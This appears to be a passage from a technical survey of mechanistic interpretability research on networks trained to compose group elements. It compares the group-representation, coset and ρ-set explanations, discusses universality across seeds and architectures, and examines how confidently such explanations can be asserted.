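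According to the related-work survey in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, Marchetti and different co-authors showed in 2024 that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to recover the group's Fourier transform. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the group acts on the input. A composition network's output must change when an input changes, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. The survey also cites a 2025 paper by Tian that derives scaling laws for when such features emerge in group arithmetic.

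### Why squares don't explain cosets

A neuron with rank-one weights follows cosets only if some group element other than the identity also leaves $b$ unchanged. The 2026 theorem doesn't include this second condition, and a symmetry argument suggests that it is false for squaring neurons.

Rotating $a$, $b$ and $b'$ independently changes neither the energy nor the random starting distribution, so among neurons that settle on a real irrep, the final directions must be uniformly random. In the standard irrep of S5, the vectors fixed by some non-identity element lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. A random $b$ has probability zero of lying in one of them, so a squaring neuron in this idealised setting almost never follows cosets.

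The same symmetry determines what a very wide network of such neurons computes. Averaging one neuron's output over random unit vectors gives

$$\Big\langle \big(b^\top\rho(x)a + a^\top\rho(y)b'\big)^2\; b^\top\rho(z)b' \Big\rangle = \frac{2}{d^3}\,\chi(xyz^{-1})$$

The leftover squares vanish because reversing $b$ or $b'$ changes their sign. For S5, this appears to supply the accuracy condition that the paper could check only by experiment for non-commutative groups. It would also mean that GCR, rather than the coset account, correctly describes these networks.

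The ReLU networks do follow cosets, so something that the idealised setting omits must be responsible. One plausible cause is the ReLU. The energy of a squaring neuron depends only on averages of products of two matrix entries, which are the same in every direction. The energy of a ReLU neuron also depends on averages of products of more than two entries, and these vary with how a vector lies relative to special directions such as the five vectors of S5. Another possible cause is that the neurons affect each other later in training.

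An experiment could help to separate these explanations by training squaring and ReLU networks on S5 with the same settings and measuring how closely their neurons follow cosets. If the squaring network's neurons don't follow cosets, the theories described here explain the irreps and the rank-one matrices, but the coset structure must come from the ReLU.

### Held-out pairs

The theorems on maximum margins, gradient flow and sequences all assume that the network trains on the full table, but the S5 networks trained on less than half of it and still learned the rest. Averages over the full table separate neatly into irreps because every element appears equally often in every position. A random 40% of the table lacks this exact symmetry.

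The theorems therefore explain why a network trained on every pair would organise its answers by irrep. They don't explain why a network that could memorise its training pairs goes on to learn the pattern behind them, or why the S5 networks generalised only after a long delay. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* lists training on part of the table, and grokking in particular, among its open problems.

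## Do different networks learn the same solution?

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on each of seven groups, using four random seeds each time, for a total of 56 networks. They also trained 50 more networks with the simpler architecture on S5, changing only the random seed. For each network, they listed the key irreps, those whose characters correlate with the network's scores, and measured how much of the network these irreps account for.

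### Seven groups and two architectures

The averages for the simpler architecture were as follows. D59 and D61 are the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides.

| Group | Left embedding | Unembedding | Hidden neurons | Test loss | Loss with only the GCR terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 90.3% | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| C118 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% | $5.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ |
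| D59 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 87.7% | $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| D61 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 87.6% | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| S5 | 100% | 94.1% | 88.9% | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| S6 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| A5 | 99.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The percentages for transformers were similar, at 94–100% for the embeddings and unembeddings and 84–95% for the hidden neurons. In both architectures, most of the hidden-neuron percentage comes from $x$ and $y$ passing through separately, and only 8–17% comes from the part that depends on the product.

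High percentages are impressive only if a network has few key irreps, because a network that used every irrep would score 100% automatically. Even random weights on S5 would have about 14% of their variance in the sign and standard irreps.

The last column shows that keeping only the terms GCR uses lowers the loss for the five non-commutative groups. For the two cyclic groups, it raises the loss several hundredfold, although a loss of 0.007 still means about 99% confidence in the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues say that keeping only these terms doesn't affect performance, but in the C118 transformers the average loss rises from $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.26. One bad run out of four could account for much of that average, but the cyclic networks clearly get some of their confidence from terms that GCR leaves out.

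### Fifty networks on S5

The 50 S5 networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps. The standard irrep times the sign and the two five-dimensional irreps were each learned less often, at about the same rate. No network learned the six-dimensional irrep. Networks most commonly had two key irreps, typically sign and standard as in the main S5 model, but some had more.

Chughtai and colleagues had guessed that networks would tend to learn low-dimensional irreps. The two four-dimensional irreps are the smallest faithful ones, so the researchers predicted that each network would learn one or both of them and nothing larger. The five-dimensional irreps contradict this prediction.

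Networks consistently learned the sign irrep first and generally learned lower-dimensional irreps before higher-dimensional ones, though not always. Marchetti and colleagues' theory for squaring neurons also predicts that lower-dimensional irreps come earlier. In the main model, the sign appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. In a separate run, the network grokked in two phases because it learned different irreps at different times.

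Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks, even though they have more parameters and four times as many hidden neurons. So a shortage of neurons can't be limiting the number of irreps a transformer learns.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded from these results that the networks show weak but not strong universality. Every network appeared to use the same family of irrep circuits, but which circuits it learned, how many, and in what order varied between seeds.

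Chughtai and colleagues still saw promise in a "periodic table" of features. For this task, the table would be the group's list of irreps, and each trained network contains some of the entries. If realistic tasks had such a list, researchers could recognise familiar features in a new model instead of starting again. They also suggested that the initial weights might reveal in advance which entries a network will learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* makes this plausible, since it later proved that a squaring neuron's random initial weights almost always lead it to one irrep.

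### Why the standard irrep beats its twin

Networks learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign representation, though both have dimension four. This puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, because the product performs better for the same total weight.

The characters show why. Under the standard character, the right answer leads the closest wrong answers by 2, and these differ from it by one swap. Multiplying by the sign changes their scores from 2 to −2. The closest wrong answers are then those that differ from the right answer by a three-cycle, or by a three-cycle and a swap. They score 1, so the right answer leads by 3 under the twin.

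Most networks also learn the sign, which removes this advantage. Adding the sign character with equal weight increases the standard irrep's lead to 3 and leaves the twin's at 3. The networks still learn the standard irrep more often than its twin, which equal leads don't explain.

Wu and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of neurons each circuit needs. The standard irrep permutes five vectors. In its twin, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so the smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, the original five and their opposites. A complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 10² = 100 for the twin.

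Their appendix lists the smallest ρ-set for every irrep of S5:

| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Stabilizer | Neurons in a complete circuit | How often the 50 networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | S5 | none needed | not counted |
| sign | 1 | 2 | A5 | 4, or 2 with a bias | most often |
| standard | 4 | 5 | S4 | 25 | most often |
| first five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | F20 | 36 | less often |
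| standard times sign | 4 | 10 | A4 | 100 | less often |
| second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | D12 | 100 | less often |
| six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | C6 or S3 | 400 | never |

(Wu and colleagues give 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep. But the stabilizer they list has 12 elements, so the set has 120/12 = 10 vectors, one for each pair of objects.)

They write that ordering the irreps by ρ-set size matches their order by learning frequency, whereas ordering them by dimension doesn't. The match is good at both ends of the table but weaker in the middle. The first five-dimensional irrep needs only 36 neurons, close to the standard irrep's 25, yet networks learned it about as often as the two irreps that need 100. Ordering by dimension correctly places the six-dimensional irrep last and goes wrong mainly on the twins, so the evidence for ρ-set size comes largely from that one pair.

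Training networks on S6 would test the effect of ρ-set size separately from that of dimension. S6 has four five-dimensional irreps, two with smallest ρ-sets of six vectors and two with smallest ρ-sets of 12. If ρ-set size matters, networks should learn the first pair more often.

The number of neurons also doesn't explain how training tends to produce the smaller circuit, since gradient descent never compares two finished circuits. Smaller circuits may have all their ordered pairs covered sooner. If 50 neurons were each assigned an ordered pair at random, they would cover about 87% of the standard irrep's 25 pairs but only about 39% of the twin's 100.

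The ReLU probably matters here too. For squaring neurons with small scores, the energy formula in the previous section depends on the irrep only through its dimension and the neuron's coefficient matrices. Random starting weights favour neither twin, so squaring networks should initially develop both equally. The comparison of squaring and ReLU networks suggested earlier could also test this, by counting how often each twin appears.

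### What survives if the networks don't multiply matrices

Chughtai and colleagues based their 2023 conclusions on the assumption that the networks use GCR, but many of their measurements don't depend on it. They identified key irreps from the scores and then looked for them in the weights. Neither step requires knowing how the ReLUs combine the inputs. The finding that networks with different seeds learn different irreps therefore holds whichever mechanism is right.

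The evidence for weak universality is less secure. High explained variance shows that the networks draw on a common set of irreps, but they could still combine them in different circuits. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined have neurons that use single irreps and follow cosets, but 45 of their 100 S5 networks depart from the complete ρ-set circuit. Weak universality therefore has strong support at the level of single neurons, but at the level of whole circuits it is established for only about half of the S5 networks, unless someone finds a broader family of circuits that includes the rest.

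If cosets are the real features, the results of Stander and colleagues suggest that strong universality holds for part of each network. All 128 of their S5 models had sign neurons and neurons for the subgroups that fix one object. Neurons of the second kind can use only the standard irrep, apart from a constant. The 2023 results for the standard irrep were less uniform, possibly because a few neurons can exist without contributing enough to the scores to count as key.

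The models still varied in which other cosets they used, since many mixed several kinds of subgroup. The strong form therefore still fails when networks are compared by cosets instead of irreps.

The ρ-set description makes strong universality even harder to satisfy. Two networks can both use the standard irrep but have different vectors $a$, so their scores for wrong answers differ. They could also use different ρ-sets, such as the five vectors or the ten sums of two of them. Counting irreps would not distinguish these networks.

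The periodic table would need the same refinement. Its entries would be ρ-sets instead of irreps, each with a direction $a$ that can vary continuously. The table would still be useful for recognising a circuit, but knowing the entry wouldn't be enough to predict a network's scores.

### Approximate cosets in modular addition

Modular addition seemed to be a clearer counterexample to universality. In 2023, Zhong and co-authors reported that transformers trained on this one task can learn two different circuits, which they called the clock and the pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits are versions of one algorithm, and that this algorithm also covers the coset circuits that networks learn for permutation groups.

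Their main idea is the approximate coset. In addition modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has left input $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11x/66) = \cos(2\pi x/6)$. This depends only on the remainder of $x$ on division by 6, so it is constant on each coset of the multiples of 6. The group modulo 67 has no useful subgroups, because 67 is prime. But at the same frequency, adding 6 to $x$ moves the neuron's angle by only 1/67 of a turn (ignoring whole turns), so $x$, $x+6$ and $x+12$ still get similar values. An approximate coset is a run of elements spaced like this, extending any number of steps on either side of a central element.

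The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives a way to solve modular addition with exact cosets. For addition modulo 66, the answer's remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 determine it, because 66 = 6 × 11 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and the two cosets have exactly one number in common. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets. Each frequency gives higher scores to answers in some region, and adding the scores from several frequencies singles out one answer.

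They prove that a first-layer neuron whose input is a sum of two cosines activates on an approximate coset containing the right answer. This is weaker than it may seem, because an approximate coset can be any length. For example, suppose a neuron modulo 113 has frequency 1 and no phase shifts. For $x = y = 20$, its output is about 0.89 out of a possible 2. But its output weight for the right answer, 40, is proportional to −0.61, so the neuron lowers that answer's score.

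Strong activations are more informative. If $X$ and $Y$ are the angles for the two inputs, the neuron receives

$$\cos X + \cos Y = 2\cos\frac{X+Y}{2}\cos\frac{X-Y}{2}$$

So if a neuron's output is above 1, the answer's angle $X+Y$ must be within a third of a turn of the neuron's preferred angle. "Approximate coset detector" describes a neuron reasonably well when it is strongly active, but not in every case where its ReLU is on.

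### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many frequencies are enough. They model the score of $z$ as a sum of cosines over $m$ randomly chosen frequencies $f_\ell$:

$$h(z) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(z - x - y)\Big)$$

With probability at least $p$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2p)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

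For $n = 113$, $p = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough and give a lead above 0.4, far more than a single frequency gives. Making the modulus a thousand times larger raises the number needed only from four to ten, because this number grows with the logarithm of $n$.

This formula for the scores is half the GCR score for cyclic groups. McCracken and colleagues say the coset work refuted GCR's claim to universality, but their theorem about frequencies applies equally to GCR. The two accounts differ on what the neurons do, but their idealised scores are the same up to a factor of two.

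The experiments support the logarithmic growth. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of learned frequencies in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks, across prime and composite moduli of very different sizes. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted sinusoids in networks with one to four hidden layers. After this replacement, the simpler networks kept 100% accuracy under many training settings, but later layers of the transformers needed extra terms that depend directly on $x+y$.

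Unlike the other architectures, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding either embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. This matters for universality because a small change in architecture changes which features the network learns. It may also help explain why the 2023 networks, which had embeddings, used only some of the available irreps, although the maximum-margin theorem requires all the non-trivial ones.

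Modulo 66, the networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets disproportionately often. McCracken and colleagues take this as strong evidence for their account. But they also say that networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that fit no exact coset. A network that used the exact theorem would need at least two frequencies that give exact cosets. So exact cosets seem to help, but the networks don't rely on them alone.

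### Do clocks and pizzas have the same geometry?

The clock and pizza circuits differ in what reaches the hidden layer. Both place each input at a point on a circle. The clock circuit then computes the point at angle $X+Y$, which requires multiplication. The pizza circuit adds the two points as vectors, which gives a point inside a disc. That point lies on the line through the centre at angle $(X+Y)/2$, and its distance from the centre is twice the factor $|\cos((X-Y)/2)|$ that appeared earlier in the scores for modular addition.

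Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared four architectures on addition modulo 59. They grouped all the neurons with the same frequency, rather than looking at single neurons, and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs $(x, y)$. For the clock and pizza examples, they used models trained by Zhong and co-authors.

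| Architecture | Shape | Directions that explain the variance |
|---|---|---|
| transformer with learned attention ("clock") | disc | 2, over 99% |
| transformer with uniform attention ("pizza") | disc | 2, over 99% |
| simple network that adds the embeddings | disc | 2, over 99% |
| simple network that keeps the embeddings separate | torus | 4, about 25% each |

The model thought to use the clock algorithm turned out to have representations that form a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. Its architecture didn't force this result, because learned attention could have multiplied the inputs, as the clock algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds of circuits and concluded that the clock algorithm, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally in practice. They claim only that removing this apparent counterexample "restores the possibility" of universality.

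For the simple networks, the shapes follow almost directly from the architecture. Each neuron receives a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. If both functions are cosines of one frequency, four numbers describe every neuron's input: the cosine and sine of each angle. If every neuron uses the same phase for both $x$ and $y$, two numbers are enough and the torus becomes a disc. The shape describes what enters the ReLUs, so it doesn't determine what the network computes with them.

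The Fields Institute talk abstract *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks* describes the shapes as equivalent across hundreds of networks, up to projection. The disc is a projection of the torus, but the difference between them affects the scores. If the left and right phases vary independently and evenly, one can relabel them as one does the vectors of a ρ-set, and the score depends only on $x+y-z$. If the phases are equal, the extra factor $|\cos((X-Y)/2)|$ remains and the network isn't bi-equivariant.

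The activations fit this calculation. In the three disc networks, neurons respond most strongly when $x$ is close to $y$. In the torus network, which most resembles the S5 networks, the total activation is almost even across input pairs. The evidence therefore supports a family of at least two solutions, as weak universality would predict.

### Extending the claim to other groups

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate coset circuits. At the time, they had studied only cyclic groups themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutation groups. They said the main gap in their evidence was the groups between these two kinds.

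McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report that the inputs to neurons concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports that simple networks and transformers all learn the same divide-and-conquer algorithm, and that the number of neural representations grows only logarithmically. Each representation corresponds to a Cayley graph, a diagram that links each group element to the ones reached by multiplying it by chosen elements. The network computes the answer's approximate location in each graph, then adds the results.

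In D59, the smallest ρ-set of a two-dimensional irrep consists of the 59 corners of the polygon, so a complete circuit would need 59² = 3,481 neurons. A network with 128 neurons can't contain one, so there is good reason to expect an approximation. Because neighbouring corners point in almost the same direction, a much smaller sample of pairs could approximate the full sum.

*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose elements are lists of numbers added modulo a prime $p$, and reports neurons that activate only on coset structures. But when each list has two or more numbers, any neuron that uses one non-trivial irrep must follow cosets, even in a network that multiplies matrices. This is because each such irrep depends only on a single weighted sum of the numbers modulo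 $p$, so it is constant on the cosets of the subgroup where that sum is zero.

A more demanding test would use irreps that rule out exact cosets. The dicyclic group of order 104, described earlier, has 12 such irreps, all quaternionic. For the conjecture to apply to neurons that use them, the definition of an approximate coset for that group would need to limit its size. Without a limit, almost any activation pattern could count as an approximate coset.

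## How confidently can an explanation of a toy network be asserted?

Two teams claimed to understand the same kind of network completely, but they described different algorithms. A third team then found that its own explanation covered only about half of its networks. All three teams could run their networks on every possible input, so missing data can't explain the disagreement. Their measurements were mostly sound, but the teams concluded more than those measurements could support.

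### What each team claimed

In their abstract, Chughtai and colleagues introduce GCR as an algorithm by which networks "may" compose group elements. They then write that networks consistently learn it and that it can be used to "completely characterize the family of circuits and features" that networks learn on this task.

The word "completely" matters because Chughtai and colleagues tested universality by comparing networks with GCR. Earlier studies had compared networks using statistical measures of similarity, and it was unclear whether these captured the right thing. Chughtai and colleagues presented their approach as an improvement because they could compare each network with a known ground truth. But that ground truth did not explain how the ReLUs combine the inputs for any irrep larger than the sign.

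They also argue that understanding composition on symmetric groups implies, in theory, understanding it on any finite group, since every finite group is a subgroup of a symmetric group. This may be true of the groups, but a network trained on a subgroup isn't part of a network trained on the larger group. For example, the dicyclic group of order 104 has quaternionic irreps, which no symmetric group has, so networks trained on S5 can't show how a network handles them.

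Stander and colleagues list as their first contribution that they "completely reverse engineer" a network trained on S5 and S6. Elsewhere in the same introduction, they claim only to have explained the most common mechanism, and say cosets describe "the vast majority" of the circuits. The narrower claim allows for exceptions but is still too strong, because the coset account is not specific enough to calculate a network's scores from.

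Wu and colleagues softened their claim when they revised their paper, and the softer wording fits their results better. The first version, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, described an explanation that unifies the earlier ones. The revision, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, calls it "a step towards" unifying them, although its conclusion still presents the explanation as unifying previous attempts.

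In their work on dihedral groups, McCracken and colleagues write that exact and approximate coset circuits "play a key role" in how networks learn the task. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that these circuits fully explain the network, because it remains true if the network also does other things. But it is harder to test, since it doesn't imply how accurate a network with only those circuits would be.

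### What each kind of evidence can support

An explanation can make claims about what information a network contains, which of that information the network uses, how its neurons combine, and which networks the explanation covers. Some of these claims can be right while others are wrong, so each needs its own evidence.

| Evidence | What is present | What the network uses | How neurons combine | Which networks |
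|---|---|---|---|---|
| correlation | strong | none | weak | only those measured |
| ablation | some | strong | weak | only those tested |
| intervention on the mechanism | some | strong | strong only if rival accounts predict a different result | only those tested |
| replication | confirms the measurement | confirms the measurement | none by itself | strong |
| proof with a high bound | some | some | strong | one network at a time |

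The correlation between a network's scores and the characters shows that the hidden layer contains the entries of $\rho(xy)$. It doesn't show how the network computed them, because counting shared cosets produces the same characters. The mistake in 2023 was to conclude from the presence of these entries that the ReLUs had multiplied matrices to produce them.

Chughtai and colleagues repeated their ablations across seven groups and two architectures. Removing the $\rho(xy)$ terms for the key irreps raised the average loss on the training pairs to between 6 and 12 for the simpler networks, and to between 9 and 292 for the transformers. This is strong evidence that the networks use these terms. But a network that tracks cosets would use them too, so the ablations, like the correlations, can't rule out coset tracking.

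The ablations of Stander and colleagues also show less than they first appear to. Removing every neuron with a coset score $C_H$ of 1 or more left every S5 model at least 98% accurate, but this removes only about one neuron in 128.

A stricter threshold gives a better test. At $10^{-5}$, the median model loses 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three quarters of the models still have 100% accuracy. At $10^{-7}$, the median model loses 42 neurons and the median accuracy is still 100%, though accuracy collapses in many models. So the neurons that follow cosets most closely are usually enough to solve the task. To credit this to cosets, one would also need to know how accurate the models remain after losing the same number of neurons at random, since a model often has several neurons for the same coset.

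Stander and colleagues recognised that observing a circuit wasn't enough, so they designed interventions to break it in predictable ways. Their predictions held, but they also held in networks that had no cosets to track. Their mistake was to treat a successful prediction as support for the coset account without checking whether rival accounts predicted the same result.

Both later teams confirmed that neurons concentrate on single irreps, and Wu and colleagues also confirmed that neurons follow cosets, so these observations are now secure. Replication didn't settle what the measurements meant, and a new analysis of similar networks exposed the disagreement.

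A high proved accuracy bound is the best evidence so far about how the neurons combine, because the verifier has to compare the whole network with an idealised one. It doesn't rule out other explanations, since one that led to a different idealised network could get a similar bound if that network were just as close to the real one.

The proofs also showed that the ρ-set account does not cover every network. The number of exceptions depends partly on the method used to find them. One version of the paper by Wu and colleagues identifies 38 exceptions among the 100 S5 networks and gives a mean bound of 82.3% for the rest, while another identifies 45 and gives a mean of 91.7%. The mean over all 100 networks is about the same in both versions, so the higher figure comes mainly from excluding more of the networks with poor bounds.

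### Was the first explanation wrong?

Whether Chughtai and colleagues got the networks' main operation wrong depends on what it means for a network to multiply matrices.

Halving the contributions of both inputs to every neuron halves every hidden value, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s/2)$ is half of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and the 2023 networks have no bias that could change this. The part of the hidden layer that contains $\rho(xy)$ is therefore halved too. But the product of two halved matrices is a quarter of the original product, so none of these networks can multiply arbitrary matrices, whatever weights it has learned. A network of squaring neurons passes this test, because halving the input to a square gives a quarter of the output.

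Even the sign circuit fails it, since that circuit multiplies correctly only because its inputs are always +1 or −1.

A defender of GCR can limit its claim to the 14,400 pairs of matrices that occur in the task, since the networks never receive halved matrices. Any network whose hidden layer contains $\rho(xy)$ would then count as multiplying matrices, including one that compares where $x$ and $y$ send particular objects. The second step of GCR would therefore show only that $\rho(xy)$ is present, which we already know, and not how the network computes it.

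A more informative version of GCR would specify which intermediate quantities the neurons compute to get $\rho(xy)$, such as products of individual matrix entries. Chughtai and colleagues found such a calculation in the weights only for the sign irrep. For the larger irreps, the multiplication step is therefore either false or too vague to describe a mechanism. This criticism doesn't affect the other two steps, since the embeddings contain matrix entries of the key irreps and the scores correlate with characters.

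### Do the accounts describe different levels?

On a more generous view, all three accounts are partial descriptions at different levels. GCR describes the scores the network assigns, the coset account describes what single neurons respond to, and the ρ-set circuit describes how the neurons together produce the scores.

GCR can be a useful description of the network even if the ReLUs don't multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues used it to define two losses, which they tracked during training to follow what happens before a network groks. The restricted loss keeps only the terms that GCR uses, so it measures how well the general solution works on its own. The excluded loss removes those terms and is computed only on the training pairs, so it measures how well the network has memorised them.

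In the main S5 model, the excluded loss fell at first as the network memorised its training pairs, then rose as the network came to rely on the general solution. The restricted loss started to fall before performance on held-out pairs improved sharply, so the general solution was forming while the network still appeared only to have memorised. These measures depend on the $\rho(xy)$ terms and not on how the ReLUs produce them, so the dispute about mechanism does not affect this finding.

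But the accounts also overlap, and there they can conflict. GCR predicts ties between wrong answers that a ρ-set circuit scores differently. Predicting which wrong answer a network ranks second requires knowing the circuit's direction $a$, which GCR leaves out. So GCR is only an approximate description even of the scores.

This view fits the evidence better than the claim that the 2023 account was simply wrong, but it requires dropping the claim that either older account is complete. Some real disagreements also remain, such as whether a neuron's weights are nearly constant on cosets. Stander and colleagues were right about this property, which was missing from GCR.

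### Is there a single right explanation?

A more radical possibility is that the question has no unique answer. For example, one can say that the sign circuit multiplies two signs, computes an exclusive-or, detects whether $xy$ lies in the coset of odd permutations, or is a ρ-set circuit for the set $\{+1, -1\}$. All four descriptions fit the same weights and predict the same output on every input, so choosing between them is a matter of vocabulary.

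In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and co-authors asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network similarly determine a unique explanation. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which take and return only true or false, and kept the networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations.

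Méloux and co-authors tested two strategies for explaining a network. The first finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interprets it. The second starts with candidate algorithms and searches the network's activations for a match. Neither gave a unique explanation. Under the first strategy, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and even a single circuit could have several interpretations. Under the second, several algorithms could match the same network, sometimes in more than one place each. Méloux and co-authors suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation lets us predict and control the network.

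The second strategy often relies on causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. They replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Stander and colleagues drew on this approach for their interventions.

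In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and co-authors showed that the result depends on how flexible the matching is. If the matching can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the activations, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which could not do the task but, with a flexible enough matching, still passed 100% of the intervention tests for an algorithm that solves it.

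The group composition accounts differ in how much of this flexibility they allow. The ρ-set account gives a formula for every weight, leaving only a shared vector, a pair of vectors from the ρ-set and a few scale factors to fit. This formula can be checked directly against the weights, and many networks don't match it. The coset account leaves the values and the output weights open, so more networks fit it. Approximate cosets are even more flexible, since they can be any length.

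So non-uniqueness is less of a problem for explanations that specify more. The ρ-set account may still have equivalent descriptions in other terms, but they would all have to specify the same weights. GCR and the coset account led researchers to look for different patterns in the weights, and researchers could check whether those patterns were there. The results on Boolean functions therefore don't show that the dispute between the two accounts had no factual content.

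### Does the lesson carry over to large models?

Few networks are easier to study than these. Stander and colleagues had every possible input, a complete basis for the functions the network could represent, a fairly small model, and a deterministic task that mathematicians understand well. They still found the project challenging, and they expect real models to be harder. They urge researchers to treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

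They also warn that several theories can fit the same observations, especially if the observations cover only a small part of what the network might encounter. The problem can remain even when the observations cover every possible input, as they did for the group composition networks. Researchers who study large models often use the same methods, looking for information in the activations and then deleting it to see what happens. If these methods couldn't distinguish two mechanisms on a complete set of 14,400 inputs, there is little reason to expect them to on a sample of text.

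However, group composition may be unusually easy to describe in several equivalent ways. Theorems show that counting cosets gives sums of characters, and that a coset detector computes an entry of a matrix product. Two rival explanations of how a language model handles a sentence usually have no such theorem connecting them, so they are more likely to make different predictions.

New inputs are also easier to find for a language model. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. It might pick the name that appears only once, or it might pick the name that appears first. A sentence in which the first name appears twice would distinguish these explanations. S5 allows no such test, because there are no further elements to try and every serious explanation already predicts the right answer on every pair. Researchers can distinguish the explanations only by the details of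 the scores and the network's internals.

This advantage has limits. A researcher can write a sentence that distinguishes two explanations only after thinking of both, and Chughtai and colleagues weren't testing GCR against cosets in 2023. A large model might also use each mechanism on different sentences, so a few well-chosen examples wouldn't show which one it uses in general.

The ρ-set account covers about half of the S5 networks, but this proportion is a poor guide to how often explanations of large models will fail. For S5, checking every input is easy, and the difficulty is finding an explanation that covers every trained network. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that studying one network isn't enough to understand others trained on the same task, and they did not test whether their results extend to larger models that do practical tasks. Someone checking a particular deployed model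 needs to understand only that model, but on far more inputs than anyone can list.

The idea behind the control experiment on addition modulo 53 is easier to apply to language models. Researchers rarely have a language model that they know lacks a particular mechanism, but they can always randomize a model's weights. If an explanation passes the same tests on the randomized model, the tests provide little evidence for it.
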